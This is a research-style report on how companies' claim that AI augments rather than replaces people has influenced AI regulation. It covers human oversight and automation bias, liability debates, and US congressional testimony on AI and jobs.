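# How the claim that AI augments rather than replaces people has shaped AI regulation

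## What augmentation, automation and human oversight mean

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do, and automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. Since about 2016, technology companies have told the public, regulators and legislators that AI is meant to augment people. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, for example, calls for AI that enhances human intelligence "rather than operating independently of, or replacing it".

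The augmentation claim matters to lawyers as well as workers. Some laws on automated decisions apply only where a machine decides without a person. Others require whoever runs the machine to have a person oversee it. A company that can show its software only assists someone may therefore face lighter duties, or none.

### Tasks, jobs and decisions

People apply both words to tasks, to jobs and to decisions, and a statement that is true of one can be false of another.

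Economists usually start with tasks, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call the building blocks of work in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. In their scheme, a labor-augmenting technology makes workers more effective at tasks they already do. For example, an electrician finishes an installation faster with an electric cable stripper than with a hand tool. An automating technology takes over the task, as a robot would if it installed the cable by itself.

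A job is a bundle of tasks, and a tool that helps with the tasks does not always help the person who holds the job. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an uncertified beginner through every step of a repair. The other recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still needs experience to use it. A vendor could honestly describe either tool as assisting a technician, but the tool for beginners would push down mechanics' pay, because airlines would stop paying for skills they no longer needed. Even a labor-augmenting tool has an uncertain effect on earnings, since higher output can lower the price of the work. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies tasks by how technology may change them, even requires a technology to cut the human labor a task takes before counting it as augmenting that task.

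Whether most AI use counts as augmentation can depend on how researchers define the term. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts people's conversations with Claude into patterns of use. One is the "feedback loop", in which the person keeps returning results to the model until the work succeeds. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) counts feedback loops as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them as augmentation, and on that basis reports that 78.7% of the AI use it examined is augmentation. Feedback loops make up 32.5 percentage points of that total, so counting them as automation would lower the augmentation share to 46.2%. Some researchers use a scale instead of two categories. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) has five levels of human involvement, starting with an AI agent that handles the task alone, and counts the lowest two as automation.

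Whether a decision is automated depends on who or what settles the outcome, regardless of people's hours and wages. A bank could let a program decide every loan application while keeping all its loan officers on the payroll, or it could dismiss half of them and leave all the decisions to the rest.

### One loan program, several arrangements

The same program, with no change to its code, can automate a decision or augment the person making it. For example, a lender might use a program that reads loan applications and scores how likely each applicant is to repay. If the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off without anybody looking at the applications, the program has automated the decision. If a loan officer reads the file, considers the score, calls the applicant about an odd gap in income and then decides, the program has augmented the officer.

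A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has used both automation and augmentation. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, its staff decided alone from 2016 to 2020, an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided after seeing the model's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when a decision drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to record on a form, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

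A small design change can also shift the arrangement. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring company whose clients, all lenders, relied on machine-generated scores. They gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to add their own judgment to the score. The presentation of a later study, *Rise of the Machines*, describes the result as an incremental improvement on the machine.

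That later study also suggests that augmentation is not always the better choice. In a randomized experiment in car lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting (letting a program approve and price the loan) earned 10.2% higher profits than the human process, with 6.8% lower default rates. People and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. Profit is the lender's measure, though, and a refused applicant may care more about being able to dispute the decision with a person.

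The loan program can also augment some workers while replacing others. Suppose ten officers each handle 20 applications a day, and the program halves the time each application takes. Five officers can now do the work of ten. Those five still make every decision, and the program only assists them. If the number of applications stays the same, the program has replaced the other five.

Anthropic's data also show, at a larger scale, that whether AI automates or augments work depends on how it is set up. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation patterns in 77% of the transcripts it examined from the company's application programming interface (API), which businesses use to connect its models to their own software. In Anthropic's chat application, where a person types and reads the answers, use was split almost evenly between automation and augmentation.

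### Licklider and Engelbart

Researchers were thinking about how to divide work between people and computers long before AI became a commercial product. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results, while computers did the routine work of preparing for decisions. When he logged his own working hours in 1957, he found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs.

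Licklider distinguished this partnership from what he called the "replacement of men". He observed that in some large computer systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly did whatever the designers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He would not call such systems symbiotic. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected the cooperative period before that to be long, perhaps 10 years, perhaps 500. The augmentation claim, as a statement of what AI is for, is much stronger than Licklider's position.

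Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* for the US Air Force's research office. Engelbart (1962) defined the title phrase as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. He gave the example of an architect working at a screen with a computer, which Engelbart called a "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the computer redraws the view, looks things up and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings.

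Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artifacts (tools, including computers), language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person together with all four, so putting a computer in an office without the methods and training would be only part of what he proposed. The architect in his example also begins every step himself, whereas a loan officer may open a file and find a recommendation already there. Most of the legal difficulty comes from cases like the loan officer's.

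### Human oversight and how it weakens

Decision support is software that gives a person a score, recommendation or summary and leaves the decision to that person. Human oversight is a broader arrangement, often required by law, that lets a person understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. Its two main forms are human in the loop, where a person must act before each decision takes effect, and human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

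Spain's AI supervisory agency gives an example of in-the-loop oversight in which a system proposes how much public aid a family should receive, and an official checks each proposal and sets the final sum. If the official were on the loop, the system would award the money at once and the official would reverse mistakes afterwards. The agency's guide, AESIA (2025), advises against on-the-loop oversight for high-risk uses because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on the European Commission's website list both forms alongside "human-in-command", in which people control the system's overall use, including whether to use it at all.

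These terms describe the person's position in the process but not how much the person can do there. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to ask whether the person's answer can change the output. In their example of a route planner, a driver who is offered one route to accept or reject is doing "trivial monitoring". Picking from several routes at the end is "endpoint action", and shaping the plan from the start, with driver and machine passing the work back and forth, is "involved interaction".

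The loan officer who can only press "confirm" or halt the process is in the loop by the usual definition, but Chiodo and colleagues would call that officer a trivial monitor. They grant that the power to stop a machine is still a crucial safety role. It is most useful when the machine is about to do something harmful. It does little for an applicant whom the program has wrongly refused, because halting a refusal does not produce a loan.

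Even an officer with full power to decide may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, and researchers have measured it in experiments with radiologists and other professionals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises organizations to treat a system as though it were operating alone where people rely heavily on its recommendations, but it does not class all decision support as automated decision-making.

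The bias can vary, though. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by the information-systems researcher Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

Nominal sign-off is human approval that meets the form of a rule but has little or no effect on the outcome. Automation bias can cause it, and so can a heavy workload. An officer who must confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too short for even a skeptical officer to read a file. Lawyers use the phrase "meaningful human involvement" for review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the decision.

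It is difficult to tell from outside whether a person is reviewing a program's decisions or rubber-stamping them. An officer who agrees with the program 98% of the time may be rubber-stamping, or the program may be right 98% of the time. The informative cases are the ones where the program was wrong. In its checklist for public bodies, the EDPS (2026) ties the effectiveness of oversight to how an organization designs and carries it out.

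### Why "assist" and "replace" matter in a law

A scope rule determines which systems or decisions a law covers. The rest of the law, including any duty to explain a refusal or provide human review, applies only to those systems or decisions.

A law on credit scoring could cover only software that "replaces" human judgment, or it could cover software that "assists or replaces" it. Both versions would apply to a lender that refuses applicants automatically, but only the second would apply to a lender whose officers read the score and then decide. Under the first version, two people with the same finances and the same score could therefore have different rights, depending on whether an officer made the decision.

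Legislators have reason to prefer the narrow wording because almost any software, even a spreadsheet, assists decisions in some way, and a law that covered all of it would burden many harmless tools. A narrow rule also gives lenders a reason to keep people in charge. Critics reply that the easiest way to avoid such a law is to add a person who changes nothing. The dispute is largely a factual one about how often the added person changes the outcome.

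Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a text from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidance that an organization cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply the machine's profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

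"Replace" also usually refers to jobs when a company says its product does not replace people, but to judgment in a particular decision when the word appears in a rule that sets a statute's scope. The ten-officer lender's software replaced five workers but, on paper, did not replace anyone's judgment.

### Four degrees of evidence for influence

Similar wording in a law and a company's statements does not by itself prove that the company influenced the law, so this report distinguishes four degrees of evidence. The IBM example below is real, and the lenders are invented.

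1. **A company says something.** IBM states that AI should augment human intelligence.
2. **It asks for it in a given rule.** A lenders' association writes to a regulator and asks it to strike "assists" from a draft rule on credit scoring.
3. **The rule changes to match.** The next draft covers only software that "replaces" an officer's judgment.
4. **The rule-maker gives that reason.** The regulator's published explanation says that it struck the word because of the lenders' objection.

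Similar wording alone reaches only the first degree, because two texts can be alike for other reasons. They may draw on the same earlier source. Licklider, for example, was already assigning goals to people and routine work to machines in 1960. The company may also have borrowed from the regulator. IBM's best practices use the phrase "human oversight, agency and accountability", and the European guidelines have a requirement headed "human agency and oversight", but the resemblance does not show which took the phrase from the other, or whether both took it from somewhere else.

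A change that matches an earlier request is much better evidence that lobbying worked, though still not conclusive. Consumer groups may have wanted the same edit, or the regulator may have lacked the staff to oversee every spreadsheet. But lobbyists often make their case in private meetings, and officials do not always record why they changed the wording, so a missing explanation does not prove that the lobbying failed.

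## How companies came to say that AI augments people

Companies have used nearly the same words about augmentation to make four different claims. Suppose a vendor tells a lender that its scoring program "augments loan officers". The vendor may be describing today's product, which gives a score and leaves the decision to an officer. It may be promising to design later versions the same way. It may be predicting that the lender will keep its officers. Or it may be saying that the officer, not the program, is responsible if an applicant complains.

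The claim that AI augments people can be a description, a design commitment, a forecast or a view about responsibility, and each needs to be assessed differently. A lender can check whether a program assists its staff by watching them use it. A vendor that promises to leave decisions to people breaks that commitment if it releases a version that decides alone. Only employment figures can settle whether AI replaces workers, and they take years to arrive. Who should answer for mistakes is a question for courts and legislatures, regardless of what the vendor claims, because no measurement can settle it.

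### IBM and the "Cognitive Era"

In February 2011 IBM's Watson system beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. IBM then sold Watson to businesses as "cognitive computing", its name for systems that learn from data and from interacting with people instead of following fixed instructions. John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, explained the name in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association. Kelly complained that Hollywood and the media had distorted the idea of AI, and wrote that IBM's systems involved no "sentience or autonomy". He described them as "augmented intelligence". He also predicted that human work would become "ever-more interesting, challenging, and valuable", arguing that people had always adapted to new machines by learning new skills.

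IBM took the claim to the government before publishing any AI principles. In 2016 the White House asked the public for views on AI, and IBM sent a long response. WRAL TechWire reprinted the closing part, in which IBM wrote that AI "may displace jobs to other activities" but "does not replace them", and that people often overstated the risks. IBM also urged policymakers to make cognitive systems the "main thrust to AI policy". It asked for a general outlook rather than a change to a particular rule, so there is no legal wording to compare with the request. The White House published its report that October. In a sponsored article for Defense One's military readers (2017), IBM praised the report's examples of people and machines working together.

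Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the company's three principles, headed purpose, transparency and skills, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 17, 2017. Under "purpose", IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* commits the company to products "designed to enhance and extend human capability, expertise and potential". It also predicts that cognitive systems will not "realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" and states that they "will and should remain within human control".

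Rometty's claims about jobs were more careful than those in the principles. "We say cognitive, not AI because we are augmenting intelligence," she told the Davos audience, according to WRAL TechWire, and she called the relationship between people and machines "symbiotic", the word Licklider had used in 1960. But she allowed that automation might wholly replace some professions, as Zillman (2017) reported in *These Are IBM's 3 Tips for Using AI in Business*. Her assurance that it would not be "man or machine" covered only most of IBM's business partners. The organizers' press release, the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), left out her reservation about jobs and announced "one overarching principle", that technology must "augment, not replace" human capability and opportunity.

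The purpose principle that IBM published that day does not contain the words "not replace". Guru Banavar, IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, used them soon afterwards in an article before a lecture tour in February 2017, and IBM put them in its corporate responsibility report for that year. The company's later *Principles for Trust and Transparency* state that the purpose of AI is "to augment, not replace, human intelligence". This statement is about intelligence, though a worried employee could easily read it as a promise about jobs. On the same page, IBM opposes "taxing automation" as a substitute for investing in the workforce and asks governments to support retraining by businesses, which suggests that it expected some jobs to be automated.

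### IBM's own hard cases

In November 2023, IBM's AI ethics board published a longer account, *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023). Its design commitment is that all "AI systems developed and deployed by IBM" should augment human intelligence, as support functions and not as "completely separate, autonomous entities", though the cases that follow are more complicated.

A European bank used AI models to flag possibly fraudulent transfers. The models cut false alarms, but clerks still had too many to check and still missed significant fraud. IBM concluded that this use of AI had not augmented the clerks' intelligence, because they had become no better at finding fraud. It then used a product called AI Decision Coordination, which compares how people and algorithms performed on past cases and divides the work between them. Under the recommended plan, the models would decide some alerts, about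 0.1% of which were relevant, without routine human review. Clerks would call the customer about others, and the most suspicious would go to clerks and a specialist fraud team.

The software decides alone on the first group of alerts. The arrangement may well have been a sensible way to catch more fraud, and the clerks probably did not mind losing the false alarms. IBM writes that, "paradoxically", AI-only decisions may augment human performance, because people can spend their time elsewhere. By that definition, most automation would count as augmentation, as long as someone still had other work to do.

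In the other banking case, an investment bank used AI to process money-laundering alerts. The AI removed 30% of the irrelevant alerts without raising the bank's exposure to risk, and sorted the remaining 70% into risk categories. Analysts officially still made every decision, and at first they checked the categories carefully. After a few months, IBM reports, they began to "blindly follow" the model without considering the cases.

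IBM also recognizes that augmenting one employee can replace another. It calls this "Shift-right Intelligence-augmentation", in which a worker with an AI tool takes over so much that a colleague's tasks become obsolete. IBM also lists cost savings, including savings on labor, as one way for a company to measure augmentation, so an employer that halved its staff could do well on that measure.

### Microsoft, from partnership to Copilot

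Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was claiming that AI augments people before IBM published its principles. At a 2015 conference, he called AI inevitable and asked how to "design in the human-in-the-loop so that the human gets more leverage", in remarks published in O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016). He wanted a human in the loop to make workers more productive, whereas lawmakers who later required one mostly wanted to protect the people affected by the decisions.

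Nadella expanded on the idea in a June 2016 *Slate* essay, "The Partnership of the Future". He wrote that Microsoft wanted to build intelligence that "augments human abilities and experiences", a passage Callaham quotes in *Satya Nadella offers his thoughts on building helpful artificial intelligence*. The essay's goals for AI, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*, include assisting humanity and achieving efficiency "without destroying the dignity of people". According to Analytics India Magazine, Nadella also expected society to hold a human "ultimately accountable" for a computer-generated diagnosis or legal decision.

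These were mostly design commitments. Nadella told Quartz that he wanted to ask of every Microsoft product, "what is the augmentation, what is the empowerment?", but he preferred to treat this as a matter of design sensibility and not to "keep a score card". That is understandable in a chief executive trying to change how developers think, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a product met the commitments.

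In January 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Harry Shum, then head of its AI research, wrote the foreword to a book on AI and society, Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018). The book contains versions of all four claims:

- It describes InnerEye, a system under development that outlines tumors on medical scans for a cancer doctor to correct: "The doctor is in control at all times."
- It commits Microsoft to a design goal: "we aim to develop AI in order to augment human abilities".
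- On jobs it is cautious. It expects new technology to create work, as it usually has, but concedes that "no one has a crystal ball", and its examples include shops without cashiers and a robot that lays 1,000 bricks an hour.
- On responsibility, where AI informs important decisions about people, it wants people to be "primarily accountable".

Shum told Axios in an interview (*Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, 2018) that Microsoft did not develop AI "to replace human beings", but that AI was already better than people at some skills and would soon be better at more.

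Microsoft named its AI assistants Copilot, which implies that they help people rather than replace them. Nadella told Michigan Public (2023) that the company had thought of the product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot", with the human in control and everything the software produced treated as a first draft. The name was partly meant to remind users that AI often gets things wrong. It accurately described a program that drafts an email for someone to edit, but an airline copilot is a qualified pilot who often flies the plane, so the name could also fit software that does more of the work itself.

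### Trade associations and doctors

The claim was also useful to trade associations, which speak for many companies at once. The Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington group whose members include IBM and Microsoft, published *AI Policy Principles* in 2017. The council acknowledged fears about lost jobs but argued that most emerging AI systems perform specific tasks and "assist rather than replace human employees", which it called "augmented intelligence". It granted that AI could replace part of a job, though probably not all of it. The council was using a description of current products as a forecast. In the same document, it also asked governments to be cautious about new laws, regulations and taxes that might impede AI.

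The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, adopted the term "augmented intelligence" in its first policy on AI in June 2018 and still prefers it. The AMA explained that the term stresses AI's assistive role and a design that enhances human intelligence instead of replacing it. Kelly had used the term for Watson, which IBM had been promoting to hospitals, and IBM also lobbied over the regulation of medical software. But doctors had their own reason to like the term, since the software might replace them, so the AMA may not have taken it from IBM.

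Doctors and vendors also want the word to imply different things about liability when a patient is harmed. In a 2019 policy under the same title, the AMA argued that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. It also argued that an organization should be liable if it forces doctors to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing the risk. For the AMA, then, calling AI assistive protects doctors' authority without making them liable for all of the system's errors.

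### Who answers for a mistake

IBM's 2023 paper concludes that AI that augments people "maintains human responsibility for decisions, even when supported by an AI system". A company could use this principle to argue that responsibility for a decision lies with the person who made it. But a company principle has no legal force of its own, and a court would look at the statute, the contracts and what each party did.

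Suppose a vendor's program misreads an applicant's income, a loan officer accepts the resulting score, and the lender refuses a loan that it should have made. If the applicant sues, the vendor can argue that it supplied only a recommendation and that a person with full authority to reject it made the decision. The lender usually cannot shift the blame to the officer, because employers generally answer for the mistakes their employees make at work. In practice, then, "human responsibility" often moves liability from the company that built the system to the company that bought it, though the officer may still lose their job.

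Microsoft was more explicit about the law it wanted. *The Future Computed* recommends a negligence standard, under which an injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful. Microsoft argued that negligence rewards reasonable conduct, gives developers certainty and compensates people for harm, and that society already knows how to live with automated systems. Under this standard, a vendor that designed its product for human review could cite the review as evidence of reasonable care. If the reviewer missed an obvious error, the vendor could also cite that in its defense.

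Microsoft did not exempt itself. The same book would hold the people who "design and deploy" AI systems accountable for how they operate, and Nadella said in Microsoft's *AI must be built with empathy* that "we need to take accountability for the AI we create". But its example of unfair lending puts the mistake at the customer's end. Loan officers see a 70% risk of default, read it as "bad credit risk" and refuse everyone with that score, although nearly a third would have repaid. Microsoft's remedy is to train the officers. (Most lenders would refuse an applicant with a 70% chance of default however well they understood the number, so the example is a slightly odd one.)

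The case for holding people responsible is good when they are able to check the software. A doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to check it, and patients would be worse off. But if one of IBM's money-laundering analysts had cleared a criminal's transfer, the principle would have made the analyst responsible for a judgment that, by IBM's own account, the analysts were no longer making. In the fraud case, no clerk would decide the low-value alerts, and the responsible human would presumably be the manager who approved the division of work.

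### The companies' reasons

Companies give some technical reasons for the claim. IBM said in 2017 that its position rested on science as well as principle. Microsoft said in 2018 that computers never forget and are good at probability and at finding patterns too subtle for people to notice, while Nadella credited people with creativity, empathy and insight. If people and computers have different strengths, the two together should do better than either alone. This was a reasonable view of the systems of the time, but the argument gets weaker as machines improve at the skills credited to people.

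The economic argument relies on historical examples. Microsoft's favorite is the cash machine, which cut the average number of tellers in an American bank branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of employees rose. This depended on a large expansion, because with 13 tellers per branch, banks needed about 54% more branches just to employ as many tellers as before.

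The business reason for saying that AI augments people was to win trust. Banavar argued in his 2017 article that trust comes before adoption, and that adoption is "the only path to business success". IBM needed customers to adopt its AI. Rometty had made cognitive computing the center of her attempt to revive the company's growth, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era* reports that more than 40% of revenue already came from the businesses IBM called strategic.

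The commercial motive explains why companies chose reassuring words, but it does not make the claim false, and a tool that staff trust and understand may well be a better tool. A study described in IBM's 2023 paper suggests that workers are willing to believe the reassurance. Members of IBM's data-science teams tended to think their own work was too complex for AI to automate, and other people's work much easier to automate.

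### The same industry on automation

In May 2023, six months before IBM published that paper, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in roles that did not deal with customers. Krishna said he could easily see 30% of those roles, "getting replaced by AI and automation over a five-year period", which is about 7,800 jobs. IBM would be using the software in its own offices, so it would be among the systems "deployed by IBM" that the paper describes as augmenting and not replacing human intelligence. IBM could consistently reply that its principle is about intelligence and not headcount, and that the remaining staff would work with better tools, but the principle would then offer little of the reassurance that most people would take from "not replace".

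OpenAI never made IBM's promise. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company exists to develop, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit all of humanity. But Kelly had assured readers that cognitive systems were not autonomous, and outperforming people at most valuable work fits poorly with the idea of AI as an assistant. Microsoft, which was telling customers that AI would augment them, invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

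Microsoft's own products moved in the same direction. In October 2024 it announced autonomous agents, programs that can start a task when something happens, such as an email arriving, without waiting for a user's request. Customers could build them in Copilot Studio, so the copilot brand now included software that could start work on its own. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that most of the computer-based tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) overstated this as a forecast about all white-collar work. Suleyman's forecast still contrasted with Microsoft's 2018 statement that "the idea isn't to replace people with machines". TechSpot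 reported that he also presented "professional-grade AGI" as something Microsoft expected to sell to businesses.

Some of these statements are compatible. Copilot could have been a drafting tool in 2023, and Suleyman could still be right about 2027. Microsoft could also remain legally responsible for an agent that worked entirely alone. The design commitment is harder to reconcile with the others, because a company that plans to automate most of a profession's tasks is aiming to do more than help its members with them.

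Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. A model could follow all these rules and still do the work of an entire accounting department. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

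## What companies told legislators about AI and work

Executives who testify face follow-up questions, so they cannot always say only that AI will "augment, not replace" workers. In US hearings from 2023 to 2026, witnesses from OpenAI and IBM said that AI augments people in their tasks, but conceded that it would also end some jobs. Legislators and reporters could repeat whichever claim they preferred.

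### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and a frequent critic of the AI industry. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, said his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that displaced millions of workers, and he asked Altman whether he shared the concern.

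Altman answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was "a tool, not a creature", that people had a lot of control over how they used it, and that it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He quickly added that it would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create others that he expected to be much better. He thought softening the effects would need a partnership with industry, but "mostly action by government".

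The two statements are compatible, since a program that can do every task in a job can do the job, but they leave very different impressions. Semafor (2023) ran the headline *OpenAI CEO says AI chatbots will 'entirely automate away some jobs'*. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes Silicon Valley, repeated the other statement after a private dinner with Altman, telling CNN (2023) that AI "can help with tasks, not jobs" and that Altman's most helpful contribution had been "ramping down the hype".

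Montgomery told the senators that AI was at its core "just a tool". She expected it to change every job, create some and cause others to "transition away", and she wanted Congress to prepare people for "partnering with AI technologies". IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Its chief executive had also said that month that software could replace about 7,800 of the company's back-office jobs, which she did not mention in that answer.

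OpenAI and IBM both called AI a tool, but they asked for different laws. Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under this approach, which IBM called "precision regulation", companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses, tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine, and let them reach a real person. IBM's request fits the word "tool" better, because the law usually regulates what people do with a tool.

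Altman also thought that most users understood they were responsible for verifying what a model told them, but he worried that as models improved, users would apply less and less of "their own discriminating thought process". This tendency, known as automation bias, counts against relying on users to catch mistakes, and his own company's product could cause it.

New technologies had always brought new jobs, but Marcus doubted that the future would resemble the past. He expected artificial general intelligence, perhaps 50 years away, to replace a large fraction of human work. Altman agreed that very powerful systems would change the landscape but said he was more optimistic that people would find new things to do. His 2023 assurance about tasks covered "GPT-4 and other systems like it", and he did not extend it to OpenAI's future systems.

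### Benefits, inevitability and national interest

In these hearings, companies talked mostly about subjects other than jobs. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped short passages by theme and looked for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

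In the body of the paper, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. It labels eight as tech industry and another five as partly or formerly tech industry. Industry was the largest group on either count. The list includes academics, media executives and a state official, but nobody from a union.

Leach found three dominant ideas. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. Senators tended to drop the qualifications. Altman had said that current systems could not yet do such things, but Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. The second idea was that AI was inevitable, so trying to stop or slow it was futile. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies were building technology that served American values, and that heavy regulation would hand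 the lead to China.

Leach argues that senators took these ideas from industry, but the quotations do not always support that order. William Dally of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Leach then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker had used it at the first hearing. Dally may have borrowed it from Booker, but more likely both used a common cliché. The study shows that industry witnesses and senators used similar language, which is the lowest of the four degrees of evidence for influence.

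Augmentation is not among the three ideas, partly because two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes and none was specifically about work. Leach also did not count how often each idea came up, so the claim may have been common but not dominant. Still, the result is a reason not to give the augmentation claim too much credit. If the senators in these hearings were reluctant to restrict AI, the hope of great benefits and the fear of China explain it better than a belief that workers would keep their jobs. The claim is more likely to matter in narrower rules, where a company's duties depend on whether a person or a program makes the decision.

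### The industry's split over job losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, broke with the message that AI augments rather than replaces people. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which governments would redistribute. That summer Andy Jassy told Amazon's employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce, and Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, predicted that it would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly disagreed with Amodei.

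Amodei's forecast advertises Claude, since an employer who hears that Claude can do the work of junior analysts may want to buy it. That makes the forecast's apparent harm to his own business a weaker reason to believe him. Huang also has a commercial interest, because he sells chips to an industry that would rather not frighten governments. Neither man's motives show whose forecast is right.

The forecasts made it harder for companies to give legislators a consistent message. A senator who heard in 2023 that AI does "tasks, not jobs" could now reply that the head of a leading AI company expected it to do both. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders also released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) cite the report in *Meeting the Coming Wave* as an early sign of a new political conflict.

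### The White House's AI Action Plan

Governments were meanwhile adopting the augmentation claim. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The administration hedged much as IBM had. The plan calls for money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on employment.

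The promise closely resembles IBM's "augment, not replace", and AI companies were among those who sent the White House more than 10,000 comments before it wrote the plan. But the promise is a statement of aims, not a rule, so there is no earlier draft whose wording a company could have changed. The administration also had its own reasons for making it. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance used the augmentation claim to criticize part of the industry, saying that AI would never replace human beings and complaining that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point.

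Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified about the plan to a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the chairman, Jay Obernolte, opened by calling AI a future "driver of innovation worldwide" and gave a personal assistant as his first example.

### OpenAI returns to Congress

On the same day, the House Education and Workforce Committee began a series of hearings called "Building an AI-Ready America". OpenAI sent Chaya Nayak, who runs its certifications and its planned jobs platform. Nayak (2026) told the committee in *Testimony of Chaya Nayak* that tasks would shift, roles would change and "some jobs will go away", and that the right response was to prepare for this instead of denying it. She also presented AI as a way for people to accomplish more in their existing jobs, "not as a replacement for human work".

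Her evidence was OpenAI's own research, which found that with the right tools and training, people could do up to 56% of their work tasks significantly faster without losing quality. This does not support her conclusion about replacement because, as with the ten loan officers, faster work can mean more output or fewer workers.

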